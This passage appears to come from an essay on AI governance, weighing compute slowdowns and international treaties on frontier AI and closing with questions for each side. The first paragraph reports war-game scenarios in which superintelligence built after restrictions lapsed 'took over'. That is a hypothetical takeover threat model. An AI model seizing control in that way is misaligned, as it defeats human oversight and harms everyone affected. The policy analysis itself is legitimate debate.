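In one of the war games, the players restricted the computing power for AI development but did not make research transparent. They kept tightening the limit, but after several years they had made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and companies quickly built superintelligence, which took over. Kokotajlo recalls something similar happening about twice.

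A slowdown can also make a later race faster, because companies may keep adding chips while it lasts. Kokotajlo thinks that if an agreement collapsed, developers might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when it began. As a solution, *AI 2040* proposes that China build its new data centers in Canada and the United States build its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize or destroy them. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reader who cannot imagine Canadian voters agreeing to this. An assessment of a slowdown that relies on this safeguard should include the chance that governments never build it.

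One reply to Simmons is that nobody knows which long-term goal is best. *AI 2040* favors a managed slowdown, while Nate Soares of MIRI would prefer a complete shutdown. Winter and Bullock think banning frontier development would be a mistake. If a government chose its first step only because it led toward one of these goals, it could give up a real improvement for a goal that turned out to be wrong or unreachable.

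An analyst can also address the objection without comparing options to an ideal, by counting a step's effects on later choices as part of its value. The weighted example does this when it counts what a failed negotiation leaves behind. A domestic law that trains inspectors then scores higher than one that prevents the same harm without teaching officials anything, and a weak treaty scores lower if its members would treat it as final.

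Greenblatt thinks that partial or badly executed versions of Plan A would still help and could grow into better ones. Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down development.

Simmons still has a point, because first steps are often hard to undo. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory systems tend to persist once governments have chosen them, which is one of their reasons for delaying strict rules. But delay may also be hard to undo, since companies will keep building data centers and publishing models in the meantime.

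### Questions for each side about its own baseline

Opponents of a treaty are defending a forecast of the world without one, so they should be able to answer these questions:

- Which existing laws does the forecast rely on, and do you want to keep them?
- What would make a company delay a profitable model if the likely victims were not its customers?
- Who would pay for an accident that cost more than the company was worth?
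- If officials are too slow and poorly informed to inspect data centers under a treaty, why would they do better at enforcing export controls or responding to an emergency?
- What would you expect companies to do over the next two years, and what would show that you were wrong?

Supporters of a treaty depend on a forecast too, and they should have to answer a different set:

- What would governments and companies probably do if negotiations failed, as opposed to the worst they could do?
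- If leaders became worried enough to sign a treaty, what would the same leaders have done at home without one?
- How much of the danger comes from competition between companies in one country, which national law could reduce?
- Would failed talks, or a treaty that collapsed after five years, leave the world safer or more dangerous than if nobody had tried?
- How low would the risk without a treaty have to be before you decided that the treaty was not worth its costs?
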